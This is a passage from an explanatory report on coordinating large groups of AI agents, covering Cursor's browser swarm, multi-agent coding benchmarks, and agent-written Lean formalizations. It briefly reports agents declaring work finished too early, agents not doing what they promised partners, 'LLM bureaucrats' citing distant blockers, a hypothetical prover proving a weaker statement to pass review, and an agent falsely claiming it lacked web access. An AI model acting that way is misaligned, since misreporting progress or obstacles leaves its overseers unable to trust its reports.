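A lock can do this because only one agent can hold it at a time. Suppose a task takes one agent a time *T*, and the agent needs the lock for a share *s* of it. The group can then finish at most one task every *sT*, while a single agent finishes one every *T*, so the group's throughput cannot exceed that of 1/*s* agents, however many it has. The limit is 20 agents if the lock is needed for 5% of each task, ten if it is needed for 10% and two if it is needed for half. If the lock were the only cause of Cursor's slowdown, agents would have held it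 for at least a third of the time each task took. Updating a status line shouldn't take that long, so agents were probably keeping the lock while they did other work.

Forgotten locks quickly raise the average share of task time for which the lock is held. Suppose agents normally hold the lock for 5% of a task, but after one task in twenty it stays closed for another two task-lengths. The average share rises to 15%, and the limit falls from 20 agents to fewer than seven.

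With Carlini's lock files, no agent had to wait for another to finish its task. Only exchanges with the shared repository could delay agents. If all 16 agents ran for the full two weeks, an average session lasted about 2.7 hours. If each session had needed exclusive use of the repository for one minute, it could have supported about 160 agents.

Smaller locks can leave agents stuck when a task needs two of them. One agent may hold the lift's door file and wait for the motor file, while another holds the motor file and waits for the door file. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested this in *DPBench* with a classic puzzle in which five agents sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs both adjacent forks to eat, so if each takes the fork on its left, nobody can eat. When all five moved at once, the group got stuck in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini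 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for random moves.

Telling even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left reduced Gemini's deadlock rate to zero over 20 runs. Allowing three rounds of messages before each move did the same, but a single round made almost no difference. Builders can therefore avoid deadlock without a better model or a controller by giving agents a rule or enough time to negotiate.

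Cursor also tried doing without locks. Agents could read the file at any time, and a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for making a whole feature work, so the code kept changing for long periods without progress.

Lin first attributed this to the lack of a hierarchy. An agent that redesigns a central part of the browser risks conflicts with all the other agents, while one that corrects a small function risks very little. A later post suggests another cause, that models have learned from working on people's existing code to leave its core alone. Cursor didn't test either explanation separately.

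### From equal agents to layers of planners

Cursor then went through three more designs:

| Design | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate roles | A planner wrote a plan, an executor gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round | Coordination improved, but the slowest worker delayed each round and the plan couldn't adapt |
| Continuous executor | One agent planned, assigned tasks, merged work and judged progress | It paused at random, did workers' jobs itself, assigned too few tasks and declared the work finished too early |
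| Recursive planners | Planners split the goal and could create planners for parts of it; workers did the tasks | It ran for a week without human intervention |

In Cursor's last design, workers had no information about the larger system and never communicated with one another. Each worked on its own copy of the code, then sent a report with its results and concerns to the planner that had requested the task. Planners wrote no code. They assigned work and collected results, which made them controllers, so the project was no longer decentralized.

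Cursor also removed some central control. A single integrator agent had checked quality and resolved conflicts before work entered the main code. With hundreds of workers, it became a bottleneck, as the merge queue did in the textbook project of Gloeckle and colleagues. Workers could already resolve conflicts themselves, so Cursor dropped the integrator.

Cursor also stopped requiring every change to leave the code free of errors. Under that rule, one small mistake could halt the whole system, because many workers abandoned their tasks to fix it and got in one another's way. Once the company allowed some errors, other agents soon fixed them, and the error rate stayed low and steady. Lin recommends a final pass to produce a clean version for release. A formal project would need to isolate such errors, since a broken Lean definition stops every file that depends on it from compiling.

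At its peak, the system made about 1,000 changes per hour, and the agents wrote over a million lines of code in close to a week. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, writes that the browser "only half-worked".

Adding planners did not end duplicated work. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) compares Cursor's old system with a redesigned one. Both had to rebuild SQLite from its 835-page manual, with the same models and time limit. With Grok 4.5, the old system had more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, and 1,173 agents touched its most contested file. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. The old system also split its code into 54 packages, including three separate ones for SQL, the database's query language, while the new one used nine packages in total.

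Planners in the old system had built the same component without knowing about one another. The redesign required planners to settle design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents. A neutral agent took over merge conflicts, because workers tended to either overwrite the other change or abandon their own. After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, while the old one passed between 11% and 77%. Cursor changed many things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

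### Why the two groups did differently

The compiler project and Cursor's group of equal agents differed in at least four ways that could explain their results:

| | C compiler | Browser |
|---|---|---|
| Locked object | A separate file for each task | One file for the whole group |
| Separability | Many independent tests, until the kernel | Subsystems that had to work together |
| Tests | Large test suites, then comparison with GCC | Lin mentions no comparable reference |
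| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Apparently GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 |

The outcomes are also hard to compare. Carlini reports a finished program but not how quickly one agent could have written it, so his agents may have wasted much of their capacity too. Lin reports low throughput but doesn't explain how Cursor measured it.

The size of the locked object is a good explanation for why agents waited, but it does not explain why they avoided hard tasks, since they still avoided them after Cursor removed the lock.

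There is also good evidence that it matters whether the work can be split into independent parts. On the compiler, the same kind of agents with the same lock files worked well on independent tests, stalled on the kernel, and recovered once comparison with GCC split the kernel into smaller problems. But the comparison also gave them better tests by showing which files were at fault, so the recovery could have come from either change. Agents can pile up on one problem even with a controller, as Cursor's workers did under planners when a single error blocked everyone.

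Dividing work into separable tasks is not enough to make self-organizing teams efficient. In experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues, teams that chose their own tasks fell furthest behind teams with assigned tasks when 18 of the 20 tasks were independent. Larger self-organizing teams used more tokens than smaller ones but were no faster.

Tests may also have helped the compiler project by recording which work was finished. Carlini's agents deleted their lock files when they finished a task, but later agents could see from a passing test that the task was done. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) simulated 32 simple programs that picked tasks from a common pool. Without coordination, 78% of completed tasks repeated work another program had already done. Locks reduced this only to 64%, because a program could lock and redo a task after another program had finished it. Adding a shared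 record of finished tasks reduced it to zero. The simulated programs were not language models, so the percentages don't carry over to real agents.

The model's effect is the least certain. Carlini says Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, so the newer model probably mattered. Nobody has reported running Opus 4.6 with Cursor's shared file, or Cursor's models with Carlini's lock files. Those two runs would show whether the model or the design explains more of the difference.

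### Changes that work separately and fail together

Locks and queues can stop two agents from taking the same task, but different tasks can still conflict. Suppose one agent makes a lift's doors close after ten seconds, and another adds a button that holds them open. They agree to edit different lines, but the first agent's code stores times in seconds and the second's reads them as milliseconds. The edits merge cleanly, but the doors shut almost at once.

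*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such problems occur. Each of its 652 tasks asks for two compatible features in the same open-source program. In one setting, a single agent adds both features. In the other, two agents add one each in separate workspaces and can message each other at any time. The result counts as a success only if the changes merge and the merged program passes the tests for both features.

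| Model | Successes with one agent | Successes with two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Across all five models, pairs had 46% fewer successes. The paper gives the loss as 30%, 41% and about 50% in different places, so it is safer to rely on the raw counts.

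Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but did not raise the final success rate, measured after automatic tools had resolved the remaining merge conflicts. With ordinary merging, messages raised GPT-5's rate from 13.9% to 20.4%, but its final rate was 27.9% with or without them. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use.

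Khatua and colleagues also examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In another 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and its partner could not check because they worked on separate copies. In the other 26%, agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving questions unanswered.

Success on 46 tasks fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that must work. If every feature had the same independent chance of success, the two-agent result would imply 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual drop was steeper, although the sample is small.

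A newer study, *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), suggests that stronger models still have this problem. It gave two agents separate requests from different users. In 70 cases the two changes had to share an interface, and in 85 they required incompatible edits to the same code, although a combined solution existed. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests solved 86% of the shared-interface cases and 62% of the incompatible ones. Two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, solved 57% and 16%.

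Telling the agents about each other did not help significantly, and a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually discussed the right parts of the code but read messages too late or didn't do what they had agreed. Mediratta and colleagues deliberately built cases that need coordination. In some, two solutions that are correct separately fail when combined. In the others, the test passes only if both changes are present and use the same interface. The small benefit from messages is therefore a stronger finding than the size of the drop, which doesn't show how often agents conflict in ordinary work.

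These conflicts also occur when agents share code live. In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), up to five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents edit one document that merges simultaneous edits automatically. An outlining agent first writes a skeleton with gaps marked "TODO". To claim a gap, an agent writes its name beside it, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again. If its name is still there, the agent fills the gap.

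Pugachev proves that at most one agent can win a claim if all updates arrive before the second reading. The paper gives the median update delay as 50 milliseconds in one place and under 10 in another. If the longer figure is right, about half of all updates arrive too late, and two agents could both act as if they had won.

In 600 trials on six small web applications, parallel work ranged from 21% faster than sequential work to 39% slower, and was 13% slower on average. On the three tasks where parallel work was slower, the agents wrote 82% to 189% more code. Parallel agents took less time per character on five of the six tasks, but that doesn't help a user who has to wait longer for the finished application.

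No edits were lost, but some of the code contained duplicate declarations or mismatched types. Pugachev estimates that this happened in 5–10% of cases, but also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, so the frequency is unclear. The paper also describes the same task as loosely coupled in one section and highly coupled in another, so it can't show which kinds of task suit this method.

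### Agreeing that the work is finished

A group without a controller also needs a way to stop. Carlini's agents never had to agree on when to stop, because their program restarted them indefinitely. Cursor first used a judge to decide when to stop, then removed it, and the next version declared the work complete too early.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested agents on a very simple agreement task. Each agent starts with a number between 0 and 50, and the group must agree on any one of the starting numbers. After each round of proposals, the agents vote on whether to stop, and the game ends when two thirds vote yes. No agent benefits from any particular number, and a script could solve the task at once by always choosing the first agent's number.

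With no hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. Most failed runs ran out of rounds rather than settling on a wrong number. Groups of four agents succeeded in 46.6% of runs, and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. The larger of the two models tested, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Both models are small, and the gap between them suggests current leading models would do much better.

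A fixed rule can help agents agree even when they run on a weak model. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game, without a vote on stopping, with 15 cooperative agents on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The agents agreed in six of ten trials. When a program removed the six highest and six lowest proposals before the agents saw them, they agreed in all ten.

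Agents that agree with each other can still be wrong if they misjudge their own work. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) studied single agents that fix software bugs. When an agent's own test first passed, the experimenters asked whether it would submit the fix. It said yes in 6–7% of 439 cases. When it chose to continue, its existing fix passed the hidden tests 61–72% of the time.

An agent that continues after making a correct fix wastes computation and, as *Termination Lag* (2026) points out, may overwrite the fix before it stops. Cursor's agents instead stopped too soon, perhaps because no single test shows that a browser is finished.

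In one agent framework, counting passing tests was a more useful way to decide when to submit a fix than asking the same model for a second opinion. The second opinion came from a fresh judge, which was given the bug report, the current fix and the result of the passing test. Using the judge cut costs by 32.5% and lowered the success rate by 2.3 points, while the counting rule cut costs by 54.2% and lowered the success rate by 2.8 points.

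## Formal mathematics written by large groups of agents

A Lean proof is easier to divide among agents than a browser. Once the exact statement of a lemma is fixed, one agent can prove it while another already uses it, and Lean's kernel will reject a proof that doesn't match the statement. Gloeckle and colleagues relied on this in their textbook project. They chose Darij Grinberg's *An Introduction to Algebraic Combinatorics* because its proofs are complete, and because Mathlib has the background the book needs but little of its content. Every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, without internet access.

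### One theorem's route into the library

One result in the book concerns ways of writing a whole number as a sum. There are as many ways to do it with odd numbers as with numbers that are all different. For 5 there are three of each: 5, 3+1+1 and 1+1+1+1+1 use only odd numbers, while 5, 4+1 and 3+2 never repeat one. In the textbook system, a theorem like this takes the following route:

1. A sketcher agent reads the chapter and writes its definitions and theorem statements in Lean, with the placeholder `sorry` instead of each proof.
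2. A prover agent receives the theorem and its own copy of the repository. It searches Mathlib, tries out fragments in Lean and writes the proof. If the statement is wrong or a lemma is missing, it can report the problem or fix it.
3. The prover submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes. A mathematical reviewer compares the statements with the book, and an engineering reviewer looks at naming, documentation and structure.
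4. Each reviewer approves the request, asks for changes or rejects it. A single rejection ends the attempt. If either reviewer wants changes, or the code fails to build or merge, the request goes back to the prover with a description of the fault, for up to ten rounds.
5. An approved request waits in the merge queue until a program has tested it against the current library. If everything still compiles, the proof goes in.

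The sketcher's work passes the same two reviewers, so the theorem enters the library first as a statement with a gap and later with its proof. The second review matters because a prover could make its job easier by proving the result only for even numbers. The kernel would accept that proof, and only the mathematical reviewer could reject it.

### A to-do list that the agents write

At first, a program simply handed unproved theorems to provers. That left nobody to deal with a problem that ran across several files, so the team added an issue tracker, a folder of short text files in the same repository. An agent that hits an obstacle describes it in a new file, and other agents pick it up. Changes to this folder go through the two reviewers as well. The full set of roles was:

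| Role | Job | Runs | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketcher | Translates a chapter's definitions and statements | 85 | under 0.1% |
| Prover | Fills in one theorem's proof | 8,704 | 30% |
| Mathematical reviewer | Compares statements with the book | 6,797 | 5% |
| Engineering reviewer | Checks the quality of the code | 6,805 | 2% |
| Maintainer | Takes an open issue and makes progress on it | 6,467 | 54% |
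| Triage | Closes issues that someone has already solved | 550 | 3% |
| Scan | Looks for duplicated code and other wide problems | 307 | 5% |
| Progress | Tracks the target theorems, to stop the group drifting | 331 | 1% |

A prover edits one file, while a maintainer may change up to 14. To resolve one issue, a maintainer might replace a placeholder definition with the real one and repair every proof that depended on it. Maintainers used more than half of all tokens. Gloeckle and colleagues leave open whether a future system needs separate provers.

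The scan, triage and progress agents only partly did what the team wanted. They had broad instructions, roughly to search the repository for whatever was blocking progress, and rarely looked deeply enough to find the serious faults. The team therefore stopped the run a few times and had separate agents study each remaining target, its gaps and whatever depended on them. Those agents wrote new issues, and the main group resumed work from these. One such intervention late in the run cleared out stale issues, and the share of successful work rose afterwards.

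*Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the textbook as formalized "without human intervention". That is fair for the mathematics, since the team deliberately did not study the proofs, but people did manage the agents by adjusting prompts, adding roles and deciding which of the agents' observations deserved a closer look.

### What 30,000 runs produced

After a week, the library contained all 340 target theorems and definitions, with the theorems proved, in about 130,000 lines and 52 files. Gloeckle and colleagues spot-checked key statements by hand. Meek and colleagues later audited this library and two others and found recurring kinds of unfaithful statement that the kernel had accepted, so some of the 340 may not match the book.

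The project's headline figures, about 30,000 agents launched and 3,300 successful, suggest that nearly nine in ten failed. The breakdown of outcomes is kinder:

| How the run ended | Runs | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request merged | 3,490 | 20% |
| Request approved but never merged | 589 | 2% |
| Review rounds used up | 976 | 8% |
| Conversation limit reached | 11 | under 1% |
| No pull request | 14,192 | 9% |
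| No pull request, because another problem blocked the task | 4,668 | 10% |
| Aborted | 6,120 | 52% |

The 13,602 reviewer runs probably make up nearly all of the 14,192 runs in the fifth row, since reviewers don't submit pull requests. Excluding reviewer runs leaves about 16,400, of which 21% ended in a merge. (The paper counts 3,300 successes in one table and 3,490 merges in another.) Some merges added no mathematics because they changed only the issue folder.

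Most of the waste had mundane causes. Eight machines shared one network drive, which sometimes became so slow that copying or compiling the repository timed out. When the team restarted the system, it dropped the running agents, and these aborted runs had used half of all the tokens. The blocked runs occurred because the program kept no record of which theorem depended on which, so it kept relaunching agents on tasks that could not yet succeed.

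The cost of $100,000 is an estimate. An agent rereads its whole conversation at every turn, so over *T* turns of equal length it processes input proportional to *T*(*T* + 1)/2. Providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for text they have cached, but charge extra to store it. At the average of 55 turns, caching cuts the input bill to roughly a fifth. Without caching, the job would have cost $430,000, including $14,000 for output, so the estimate is about $86,000 for input plus $14,000 for output. The logs don't record how often caching worked. Gloeckle and colleagues expect that better software alone could cut the cost of the same job by a factor of three to ten.

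### Rabbit holes and wrong definitions

Some of the work was unnecessary. The book mentions Kasteleyn's formula, which counts the ways to cover a rectangular board with dominoes, but doesn't prove it. The agents were told to leave such results alone. But one agent wrote the formula in Lean without marking it as cited, so it looked like any other theorem with a missing proof. Provers tried to prove it, hit obstacles and filed issues, which maintainers then took up. Soon the agents were building a theory of Pfaffians, which are related to determinants and which the formula relies on. Gloeckle and colleagues call these detours "rabbit holes". They ended after the researchers changed the agents' prompts, which also set off a cleanup of the accumulated code.

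The agents behaved normally. Each saw a gap and tried to fill it, and nothing in its task indicated that the gap was irrelevant.

Definitions caused worse trouble. Three chapters each had their own version of the data type for partitions, the sums in the theorem above. Someone then wrote a fourth version for all three to share. Two chapters switched to it, but 8,000 lines of code in the third depended on its own version, so an agent proved the two equivalent and left the merger as an open issue.

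The agents wrote two versions of the Bender–Knuth involution, a map the book defines over five pages, and both were wrong. One skipped a matching step, and the other did the matching in the wrong direction. Provers proved the lemmas that held for the broken definitions. When a lemma was false, they left comments and even counterexamples, but none traced the fault back to the definition. The reviewers may have made this harder by resisting changes that would break existing proofs.

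A controller doesn't necessarily prevent agents from building on an overly restrictive assumption. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, where one agent directed the specialists, the agents assumed early on that two normalizations held at once. This made the main theorem easier to prove but limited it to a small class of cases. By the time human reviewers noticed the assumption, many lemmas depended on it, and the agents had to reorganize much of the proof.

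The textbook team also found that when prompts insisted that agents document what was blocking them, some became what the team calls "LLM bureaucrats" and wrote careful explanations of why a distant issue prevented any progress. With looser rules, agents showed more initiative but duplicated more code. The team advises leaving agents free at the start and tightening the rules towards the end.

### Why the merge queue became the choke point

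The merge queue tested one request at a time, and its 3,490 merges averaged about one every three minutes over a week. If testing a request takes three minutes, the queue can't go any faster, however many agents are working. Tests are slow because changing a file forces Lean to recompile every file that depends on it.

The longer a request waits, the more likely it also is to conflict with something merged ahead of it. If each merge has a 1% chance of conflicting with a particular request further back, a request with 20 merges ahead of it still fits 82% of the time, but one with 100 ahead of it fits only 37% of the time. Each request sent back for repair then lengthens the queue for the others. In the textbook run, agents whose requests had been sent back several times gave up and filed issues. The program launched maintainers to deal with those issues, and the maintainers submitted more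 requests.

The usual remedy is to test requests in batches. Rammal and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the textbook project's, added batching to their next system, AutoformBot. It combines the waiting requests and builds the result once. If the build fails, it searches for the first faulty request by repeatedly halving the batch. With 16 requests and one fault, this search takes at most about six builds instead of 16.

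### Where control sat

In the project's code, *RepoProver* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a Python program called the coordinator launches the agents, assigns tasks, runs the merge queue and tracks progress. It contains no language model and makes no mathematical decisions. By default it assigns one agent to each theorem or issue, so agents don't need to claim tasks and the lock problems of the browser project don't arise.

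Everything else happened through files. The team prepared a list of the chapters and target theorems. Another file described the structure of the library, and agents updated it as the library grew. Any agent could also file an issue in the issue folder, and the program turned issues into tasks. The agents therefore jointly wrote much of their own to-do list, although none could give another an order. Reviewers could veto only finished work. The group was decentralized by this report's definition, but it had a good deal of central machinery and some human steering.

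AutoformBot replaced that arrangement with an orchestrator, an agent that reads each book, draws up a graph of tasks and their dependencies, and revises the graph as the work proceeds. With Claude Opus 4.6, the system formalized 2,855 of 4,007 target statements in 26 books, or 71%.

Rammal and colleagues also ran their system without the orchestrator on a book with 39 targets. This reduced version kept the task graph drawn up at the start, and other agents still analysed failures and created repair tasks. At 600 million tokens, the complete system had finished 77% of the targets and the reduced one 64%, a difference of about five theorems. The reduced version was ahead for about the first 100 million tokens, then got stuck on hard targets that needed a new plan. Removing the agent that learned from failed attempts lowered completion further, to 57%, and removing the one that evaluated merged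 work lowered it to 51%. The controller therefore seems to have helped on this book, but less than either source of feedback.

### Fixed statements instead of one shared library

Agents can also avoid the merge queue by not merging their work. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which each theorem is a separate entry whose statement nobody can edit. An agent may prove a theorem by relying on other entries, including ones that still lack proofs. When the last of those is proved, the platform automatically marks the original theorem as proved. An agent working on a small lemma never has to download or compile the theorem that needs it.

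Agents can still write false statements even though statements are immutable. In a project on the sensitivity conjecture, one agent built its proof on a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The first agent posted a new version of the lemma that added the missing boundary condition, and the proof then worked. To discourage agents from writing several versions of the same lemma, a person approves a list of standard statements for each project, which agents are supposed to use instead of inventing their own.

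In the platform's largest project, described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days in August 2026 and proved the theorem from Lean's standard axioms. The first attempts failed. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), agents lost track of which results depended on which and repeated one another's work. They succeeded after moving to the platform and using its graph of open statements to decide what to prove next. A person occasionally set priorities but contributed no mathematics.

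Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes an incident on the final day in which a reviewer passed a false lemma because it had argued one case instead of computing it. A second agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone had started a proof.

Because the agents worked in isolation, about a fifth of all lines in the proof files are exact copies of code elsewhere in the project, and more than 300 files declare the same basic lemma. The platform also checks each proof only against the statements it relies on, and these checks alone can't rule out two lemmas that each depend on the other. The team therefore rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as a single Lean project before treating the result as final.

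Chen and colleagues compare the textbook run with some smaller projects. In one, six agents formalized the textbook *Bandit Algorithms* in 13 days and 151,000 lines, using two subscriptions that cost about $400 in total. The six were long-lived agents with newer models, while most of the 30,000 agents in the larger project ran only briefly, so the comparison doesn't show that six well-organized agents can replace 30,000. A flat subscription price is also a poor measure of the computation used. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the platform from that of the models.

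### Choir: one planner and many volunteers

*Choir* (Qi and Weber, 2026) is designed to let strangers contribute agents to a shared project, as volunteers once lent their home computers to science. A human overseer owns the project and runs an orchestrator agent, which plans the proof, writes the theorem statements and publishes them as tasks on GitHub. Contributors run agents on their own machines to prove the statements.

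A worker claims a task by commenting on it, and the earliest comment wins. The claim expires if the worker then goes silent for a day. This avoids a problem that severely hampered Cursor's agents of equal status, which forgot to release their locks. A worker that finds a theorem too hard can propose smaller lemmas, prove the theorem from them and leave the lemmas as new tasks. The orchestrator therefore needs only a rough plan, because workers who have tried the proofs supply the details.

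Since nobody knows which models the volunteers use, a program checks every submission before the orchestrator reviews it. The submission must compile from scratch, add no axioms and leave no unexplained gaps. It must also leave the published statement and the definitions it depends on unchanged. For Lean, a tool can verify this at the kernel level. For the proof assistants Isabelle and Rocq, Choir only compares the text, so a worker could change what a statement means without changing its wording.

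Choir has a controller, so it is decentralized only in who supplies and pays for the workers. Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban's *Agent Hunt* is more decentralized because it has no central plan. Its agents propose lemmas, offer bounties for proving them, and compete to collect those bounties.

Qi and Weber tested Choir on Yufei Zhao's lecture notes on probabilistic methods in combinatorics, with a few workers running models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They point out that AutoformBot formalized the same notes, so a direct comparison is possible, but they don't make one. AutoformBot completed 109 of 210 statements. Choir's paper shows that the protocol works on a small scale, but its efficiency is unknown because the paper gives no matching count, cost or running time.

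### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

The textbook and Fermat projects had published proofs to follow, but OpenAI's agents had to find one themselves. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) outlines how they did it. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, the company set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems and several easier questions. The agents ran on an unreleased model and could message others in their group. Some groups tried to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

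The agents first solved one of the easier questions. In about 50 hours, about 100 agents showed that a fluid without viscosity can develop infinite speeds even when no outside force acts on it. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution to build on. The staff also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

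After a while, staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and had received these prompts. It finished 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. The theorem is that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach infinite speed in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the millions of dollars.

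The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. They can't have held a debate in which every agent writes to every other, because a single round among 10,000 agents would take 100 million separate messages, nearly 40 times the total. Each agent must have written to only some of the others, or posted messages that many could read.

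OpenAI doesn't say whether some agents directed others, so outsiders can't tell if the group was decentralized. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Staff also did much of what a controller does by moving agents between problems and sharing results between groups.

### What a single agent might have done

The Navier–Stokes proof may be a result of coordination, but 10,000 agents that never communicated would also have had 10,000 chances to find it. If each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding the proof alone, at least one would succeed 86% of the time. Showing that communication helped would require running the same model with the same number of tokens and no communication, preferably on several problems. A single-agent run with the same budget would also be needed to show that using a group helped at all. OpenAI reports neither run.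 The stronger model, the solution for fluids without viscosity and the staff's interventions could each explain part of the success.

Gloeckle and colleagues mention that Josef Urban had a single coding agent formalize the opening chapters of a topology textbook. It wrote about 130,000 lines in two weeks, as many as the group's 30,000 runs produced in one week. Urban used a different proof assistant and easier material, so the two totals don't represent the same amount of mathematics. Even so, the size of the combinatorics library doesn't show that writing it required a group. The group's clearest apparent advantage is speed, but confirming this would require timing a single agent on Grinberg's book.

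## Errors that arise when agents pass messages

Messages let an agent use what others have found, but they also allow errors that an agent working alone could not make. Suppose a motor agent reads in a manual that the lift coasts for a metre after the motor cuts out, while a door agent writes the formula for the doors. The motor agent may fail to mention the coasting, or it may report the wrong distance and the door agent may accept it. The motor agent may also find a way to get a faulty formula past the checker, and the door agent may copy that method. Researchers have run separate experiments on each failure.

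### Information that never reaches the other agent

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much two agents lose by having to talk. They split 32 kinds of puzzle into two halves, neither of which gives the answer. In a maze, each half shows only some of the squares. In a scheduling problem, each half lists the free times of half the participants. A program scored the answers, with partial credit. Eleven models from seven providers attempted each kind of puzzle 50 times in the main tests, which had four modes:

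- One agent gets the whole puzzle, answers it and reviews its answer once.
- One agent gets both halves, still separate, and has to merge them itself.
- Two copies of the same model get one half each and exchange messages until one of them declares the puzzle finished, for at most 50 exchanges.
- Two different models do the same.

The mode with one agent and two halves shows how much of the loss comes from merging the information and how much from the conversation. These are the average scores:

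| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, two halves | Two copies, one half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 74.8% | 69.9% | 42.6% |
| Relational, such as family trees | 89.7% | 86.9% | 69.7% |
| Constraints, such as schedules | 86.7% | 84.1% | 73.8% |

Merging the two halves of a puzzle lowered a single agent's score by three to five points, and splitting the halves between two agents lowered scores by a further 10 to 27. On average, pairs scored 28% lower than one agent with the whole puzzle. The weakest models' scores fell by about half, while GPT-5 scored 99% alone and 93% when paired with a copy of itself. On the constraint puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher in pairs than alone.

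Mixed pairs scored closer to their stronger member. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano averaged 35% and two copies of GPT-5 averaged 93%. One of each scored above the 64% midpoint, at 71% or 76% depending on which model sent the first message.

Sun and colleagues sorted the failures into four kinds:

- In a grounding failure, an agent states a fact that neither half contains. A copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns when it listed the walls on a street map. Its partner corrected other coordinates but never questioned the walls, so the pair planned its route around walls that did not exist.
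- In a querying failure, no agent asks for what it lacks. Two copies of GPT-4o mini took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle, never asked each other for a specific fact, and got one of 12 entries right.
- In an integration failure, the agents never write down what they know together. A DeepSeek pair abandoned a maze after four messages, having agreed only on the first step.
- In a re-derivation failure, an answer goes through without anyone recomputing it. One DeepSeek agent drew a combined map with a wall on a certain square, sent its route through that square, and ended the conversation in the same message.

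Two thirds of the failed attempts had at least two of these failures, and 13% had none. A similar grounding failure would occur in the lift if the motor agent numbered the floors from 0 and the door agent numbered them from 1. Each agent could describe its own part correctly, but the finished formula would still apply to the wrong floor.

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues added four instructions to the prompts. Each agent had to cite a source for every number, ask a specific question in its second message, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and wait for its partner to redo the calculation before ending. Together, the instructions recovered 38% of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 52%. The first three instructions alone recovered only 10%. Leaving out any one of those three instead made a smaller difference, which could be due to chance.

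The absolute gain is less clear because the paper gives the average rise in score as 7.9 points in one place and 3.7 in another. The 3.7-point rise starts from an average of 40%, well below what the 11 models scored in pairs, so that test probably used mostly weak models.

It may be simpler for an agent to paste its information unchanged than to describe it. One agent with both halves lost only a few points, so an agent that pasted its half would put its partner in nearly the same position. DeLM's agents do something similar when they copy saved files from the board. This doesn't work if the material is too long to paste or if an agent isn't allowed to share it.

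*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or companies and kept their documents private. The agents could look up their peers in a directory, but whether they contacted a peer depended mostly on whether the task named the documents that peer held. In an antitrust case, the lead agent listed an expert's report as "not provided" in its own report, but it had never contacted the agent that had the file. Lead agents often submitted their work before replies arrived, especially in larger teams. These runs used recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so better models have not removed the problem.

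### Wrong answers that win a discussion

No agent in those runs went back to a source to test a peer's factual claim. The design partly explains this, since an agent often couldn't open its peers' documents. But some false claims were easy to test. One agent reported that it had no access to the web because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that when a peer makes such a claim, the whole group tends to accept it and stop trying.

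Debating in rounds is supposed to catch such errors. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested how much of the benefit comes from the discussion and how much from having several answers to count. They gave seven sets of questions to groups of five agents and compared debates with a plain vote on the agents' first answers:

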